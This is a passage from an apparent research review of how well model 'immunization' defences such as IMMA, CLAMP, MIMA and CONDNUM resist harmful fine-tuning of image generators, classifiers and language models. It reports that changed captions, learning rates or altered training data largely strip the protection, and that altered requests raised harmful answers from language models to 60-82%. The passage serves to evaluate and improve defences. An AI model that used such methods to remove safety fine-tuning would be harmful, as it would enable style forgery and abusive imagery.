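Every change reduced the average protection. Changing the learning rate had the largest effect, leaving IMMA with about a sixth of its original SGR and CLAMP with less than a third. The rows for the learning rate and the starting weights show the larger of two changes that Li and colleagues tried. They varied the size of the LoRA matrices for only two artists, and protection shrank there too, for example from 23.6% to 13.2% for Kelly McKernan under IMMA.

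The attacker didn't always need to know anything about the defence. About half the loss from altered pictures also occurred when the alterations were random. In a separate test on Kilian Eng's style, an even simpler change to the training pictures, made without using the model, lowered IMMA's SGR from 21.80 to 14.65 and CLAMP's from 21.47 to 15.62. These results varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of about 7 and 5 points after the change, so this one artist is only modest evidence. But random alterations also lowered SGR for all five artists under both methods.

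Captions mattered more to IMMA than to CLAMP. Li and colleagues found that IMMA's changes to the cross-attention layers amplified the text signal from the defender's captions by a factor of 58 to 111, compared with 11 to 15 for similar text about other artists. Much of the protection seems to depend on the defender's wording, whereas the attacker wants to copy the look of the pictures.

MIMA's SGR fell the most. Its average over the four groups dropped from 20.8% to 8.2% with different captions and to −5.3% with a different learning rate, which made SGR negative in all four groups.

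### Weakened protection and vanished protection

In most of these tests, the protection weakened but didn't disappear. CLAMP's SGR for Kelly McKernan fell from 37.2% to 31.9% after three changes to the data at once. For Tyler Edlin, it fell from 40.1% to 36.5% after a change of captions.

A fall in SGR can also overstate what the attacker gained, because the ratio falls when the attack gets worse on the unprotected model. For example, when the attacker used the model's weights to alter the pictures of Kelly McKernan's style under IMMA, DINO similarity rose from 0.368 to 0.405 on the immunized model and fell from 0.618 to 0.557 on the unprotected one. More than 60% of the 0.098 reduction in the gap came from the unprotected model's decline.

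An attacker with an unprotected model would have kept the original pictures, so the original attack is the more realistic baseline. Against that baseline, the average SGR for McKernan after the change is about 20%, compared with the published 16.3%. The published figures instead measure how much immunization adds when both models face the same attack.

The learning-rate results don't have this problem. Changing the learning rate lowered the average likeness on the unprotected model by only 0.009, but raised it by 0.100 under IMMA and 0.127 under CLAMP. Nearly all of the fall in SGR therefore came from the attacker's gains on the protected models.

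Li and colleagues interpret negative SGRs as cases where the immunized model is more vulnerable than the original, but the evidence for this is thin for image models. IMMA's lowest result is −1.5%, for Kelly McKernan after the combined data changes, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. MIMA's negative results are larger, and likeness was higher than on the comparison model for every artist, by 0.007 to 0.066. But the new learning rate had also weakened the attack on the comparison model, lowering average likeness by 0.023 to 0.039 in each group. An attacker with that model would have kept the old learning rate and done about as well. MIMA no longer protected the model, but it probably hadn't made the model more vulnerable.

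The tests used no human judges. The sample pictures show the styles returning, but Li and colleagues don't establish how low the SGR must fall before a viewer or the artist would consider the protection worthless.

### Classifiers and language models

For classifiers, the attacker kept the network fixed and trained a linear layer on top. The table gives CONDNUM's SGR in percent. In the last column, the attack is unchanged, but the defender immunized the model with synthetic pictures instead of real ones.

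| Harmful task | Nothing changed | Altered pictures | Different optimizer | Synthetic pictures for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 21.0 | −2.3 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Dishes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | – |
| Flowers | 5.6 | −1.4 | 0.9 | −5.0 |
| Vehicle models (VMMRdb) | 35.6 | 26.6 | 10.1 | 6.5 |

CONDNUM gave little protection on dishes and flowers to begin with. On dishes, the immunized model reached 45.5% accuracy and the unprotected one 47.7%, a difference that would hardly deter an attacker. The flower result is weaker still, because 5.6% is an average over five points in training. At the last of them, the immunized classifier reached 78.7% and the unprotected one 78.1%, so an attacker who completed the fine-tuning procedure the defender had assumed lost no accuracy.

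A developer who can't collect real examples of the harmful task might generate the pictures instead. With generated pictures (last column), CONDNUM lost most of its protection on both vehicle collections and all of it on flowers.

Altering the images also weakened CLAMP. Its SGR fell from 38.1% to 17.0% for Stanford Cars, from 20.6% to 4.8% for flowers, and from 5.2% to 3.0% for dishes. On the second vehicle dataset, its SGR was −8.8% after the alteration.

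The language-model tests used CLAMP and altered the attacker's training requests. Two automatic judges marked each answer as safe or unsafe. After fine-tuning on ordinary requests, the immunized models gave harmful answers in 0.6% to 4.8% of cases, compared with 59.8% to 82.3% after fine-tuning on requests altered for each model.

Most of that jump came from a stronger attack rather than from a flaw specific to CLAMP. For one model and judge, CLAMP made no useful difference against the altered requests, which produced a harmful rate of 59.8% with immunization and 57.8% without it. The published ratios imply that the ordinary attack had reached only about 6% on the same model without immunization, so CLAMP had been tested against a weak attack.

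### What remains untested

Li and colleagues didn't test GIFT, SOPHON, Patronus, ResAlign or meta-unlearning. GIFT is the most interesting omission because it isn't fitted to a simulated attacker, though it could still depend on the pictures and captions its designers chose. Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on objects, styles and explicit content with DreamBooth and LoRA, but those tests don't cover all the changes in the November evaluation.

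The image-generation tests cover only artists' styles and LoRA fine-tuning. They don't include private faces, explicit pictures, or attacks with full DreamBooth or Textual Inversion. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the only immunized image generator. Newer models were used only to produce training pictures, so the results don't show how immunization would work on a newer design.

The evaluation also didn't test attackers who train for longer. Li and colleagues list benign customization as a requirement, but their experiments measure only harmful fine-tuning, so a method could resist every attack they tested and still prevent ordinary users from customizing the model.

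### The defenders' best replies

Some protection carries over to attacks the defender didn't simulate. Zheng and Yeh reported transfer between DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, but showed it only with sample pictures. The November figures are better evidence, especially for CLAMP. It kept about 80% of its average SGR when the captions changed, and a defence that had learned only the details of one attack would have lost more.

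Proponents of immunization can also argue that it deters unskilled users. Qi and colleagues grant that defences which fail against the worst attacker may still make attacks harder on average, and many people probably follow the first tutorial they find. But this argument holds only if those people resemble the simulated attacker. Someone who gathers pictures from the internet, captions them in their own words and accepts a training program's default settings already differs from that attacker in several ways, without any skill or intent to defeat a defence. In the November tests, different captions alone removed more than half of IMMA's average protection. Others can also copy settings that one person has found to work.

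A third reply is to simulate more kinds of attacker. ResAlign is the most encouraging example, since most of its resistance to benign training came from varying the simulated data and settings. Li, Pang and colleagues tested Patronus across several optimizers and learning rates, and report that it resisted fine-tuning under settings not used in its training, though some of their attacks nearly restored the denoiser's original loss.

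The extra computation needn't be a serious obstacle. If a developer combined three sources of pictures, four training settings and three sets of starting weights, there would be 36 attackers to simulate. Zheng and Yeh needed six minutes to immunize a model against one attacker, so 36 would take less than four hours per concept at that rate. But one set of weights may not be able to resist all 36, and an attacker could still use a combination the developer did not simulate.

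Li and colleagues immunized models with five captions instead of one, but when the attacker used different captions, IMMA's average SGR was 8.8%, about the same as the 9.1% it had with a single caption. The five captions were close variants of one another, so the result doesn't show how a much more varied set would perform.

Li and colleagues also gave the simulated attacker the same learning rate as the real one, for the smaller of the two learning-rate changes they tested. This did not restore the protection. The average SGR was 6.0% for IMMA and 14.7% for CLAMP, compared with 6.8% and 20.6% without the adjustment, which suggests that the earlier failure did not come only from a mismatch between simulation and attack. Li and colleagues attribute the failures in their study mainly to overfitting, but this result doesn't fit that explanation well. Some settings may make the attack too strong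 for these methods to resist even when they train against it. The original methods might also need other adjustments when the learning rate changes, which would leave defenders some room for improvement.

### Starting from an unprotected model

All these tests assume that the attacker starts from the immunized model, but many attackers have no reason to. Li and colleagues wanted training pictures from a different source, so they generated them with SDXL, a public model that the defender had never immunized. SDXL could already produce pictures for each artist's name. An attacker with such a model could use it directly or fine-tune it instead of the immunized one.

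This changes how much protection a developer can claim. Suppose fine-tuning would reach a likeness of 0.80 on a new model without immunization, 0.50 on the same model with it, and 0.70 on an older model that anyone can download. The developer would measure an SGR of 37.5%. But the attacker can reach 0.70 with the older model, so immunization has lowered the best available result by only 0.10, or 12.5%. If the older model also reached 0.80, even perfect immunization of the new model would give no protection against an attacker who knew about the older one.

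Henderson and colleagues compared the released model with random weights, reasoning that an attacker can always start from those. For text-to-image models, the best unprotected model in circulation is a more demanding and more realistic baseline. It also limits the effort an attacker would put into an adaptive attack, since there is no need to break an immunized model if an unprotected one produces the same images with less work.

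Immunization can still be useful in some cases where attackers could use an unprotected model instead. A developer who immunizes a new model before its first release can keep the unprotected version private. If the new model is much better than its predecessors, attackers who want its quality have to get past the defence. This advantage could grow if other developers also protected their new models, but one unprotected release of comparable quality would remove most of it.

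What an attacker loses by using an older model also depends on the harm. A forger of paintings may want fine brushwork that only a newer model can produce. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with a fake nude may accept much lower quality, and Stable Diffusion has been good enough for researchers' attacks involving nudity and faces for years. Immunizing a new release can do little to stop that person while copies of the old models remain easy to find.
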